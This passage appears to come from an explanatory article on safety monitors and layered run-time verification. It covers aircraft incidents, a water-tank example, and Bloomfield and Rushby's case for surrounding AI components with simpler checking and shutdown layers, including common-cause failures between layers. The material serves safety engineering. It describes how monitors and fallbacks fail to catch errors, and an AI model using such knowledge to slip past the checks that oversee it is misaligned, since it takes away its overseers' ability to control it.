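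One incident that Littlewood and Rushby describe shows how much the choice of check matters. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers was producing the right commands but could not send them. A separate device was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have shown the problem much earlier. They recommend taking such checks from the claims and assumptions of the safety argument, because the mistake is often in the requirements for individual components.

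The other incident shows that a model monitor can cause harm when it mistakes real behavior for faulty data. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll that fast as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of faulty data. It triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while.

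The calculation should also include harm from false alarms. With 30% of failures invisible, the tank's monitor prevents about 0.0062 overflows a year. If it raises one false alarm a day and each one drains the tank, it does more harm than good when more than one in 59,000 drained tanks leads to something as bad as an overflow, such as a fire with no water for the sprinklers. At one false alarm a year, that limit rises to one in 160.

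### Layers with less in common

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same reasoning to argue for layered run-time verification. Strong assurance normally requires engineers to understand why a component works, but they lack that understanding of neural networks. Testing cannot substitute for it when failures have to be extremely rare. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that check its behaviour as it runs.

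The approach follows the nuclear industry, which usually has three layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range while it continues to operate, and a simple shutdown system stops it if the others fail. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system is useful because it makes disruptive and expensive shutdowns less frequent.

A self-driving car could similarly have one AI system that drives and a second, more cautious one that watches for danger. Conventional software would serve as a backup that can brake in an emergency. Nobody has to prove much about the second system, since it only has to make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable.

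The second system adds little protection if it relies on the first one's picture of the road, because both systems will miss a pedestrian who is missing from that picture. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the second system its own sensors, or at least its own software for interpreting them. It could also use a simpler picture, with a generous safety zone around every object and no attempt to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian. But two pictures will sometimes disagree, which causes false alarms. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to combine several perception systems into one picture. This avoids the disagreements, but any error in the combined picture affects every layer that uses it.

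The tank's overflow pipe serves as its shutdown system. It has no sensor, software or world model, so it works just as well against failures that the monitor cannot detect. If it handles 99% of dangerous failures, the pipe alone reduces the yearly risk from 0.01 to 0.0001, far below the 0.0038 that the monitor achieves. Adding the monitor then means that the pipe is needed about once in 270 years instead of once in 100. Power grids have a similar safeguard in relays that disconnect customers automatically when the frequency drops too far. Many other systems have no such last resort and depend much more on the monitor.

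Where the layers do share something, the remedy has to match it:

| Shared cause | Separate sensors | Separate teams | A second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level sensor reads too low | Remove it, unless both sensors fail for the same reason | No help | No help without another sensor |
| The same programming mistake in controller and monitor | No help | Make it less likely | No help |
| The fallback's proof uses the same equations as the main proof | No help | No help | Removes it if the new assumptions are weak enough |
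| The model omits the tank's tilt | Help if one measures tilt | May notice the omission | Helps if it includes tilt and a sensor measures it |
| The same pump fills and drains the tank | No help | No help | No help (the tank needs a separate drain) |
| The specification forgets the sprinklers | No help | May notice the omission | No help |

A second sensor of a different kind is better than a copy of the first. A scale under the tank, for example, would not stick as a float can. Separate teams help most if each also does its own analysis of what could go wrong. If both work from one list of hazards, they will both miss whatever is not on it.

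Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. They trace all software-related accidents to an earlier step, in which engineers check that the requirements deal with every hazard. They divide the development of a critical system into eight steps and find that the guaranteed safe AI proposal covers only three: the world model, the safety specification and the verifier. The other five include identifying the hazards and checking that the specification covers them. A mistake in either step passes into the proof, the monitor and the fallback, so people who did not write the specification should review it before anyone builds the layers.
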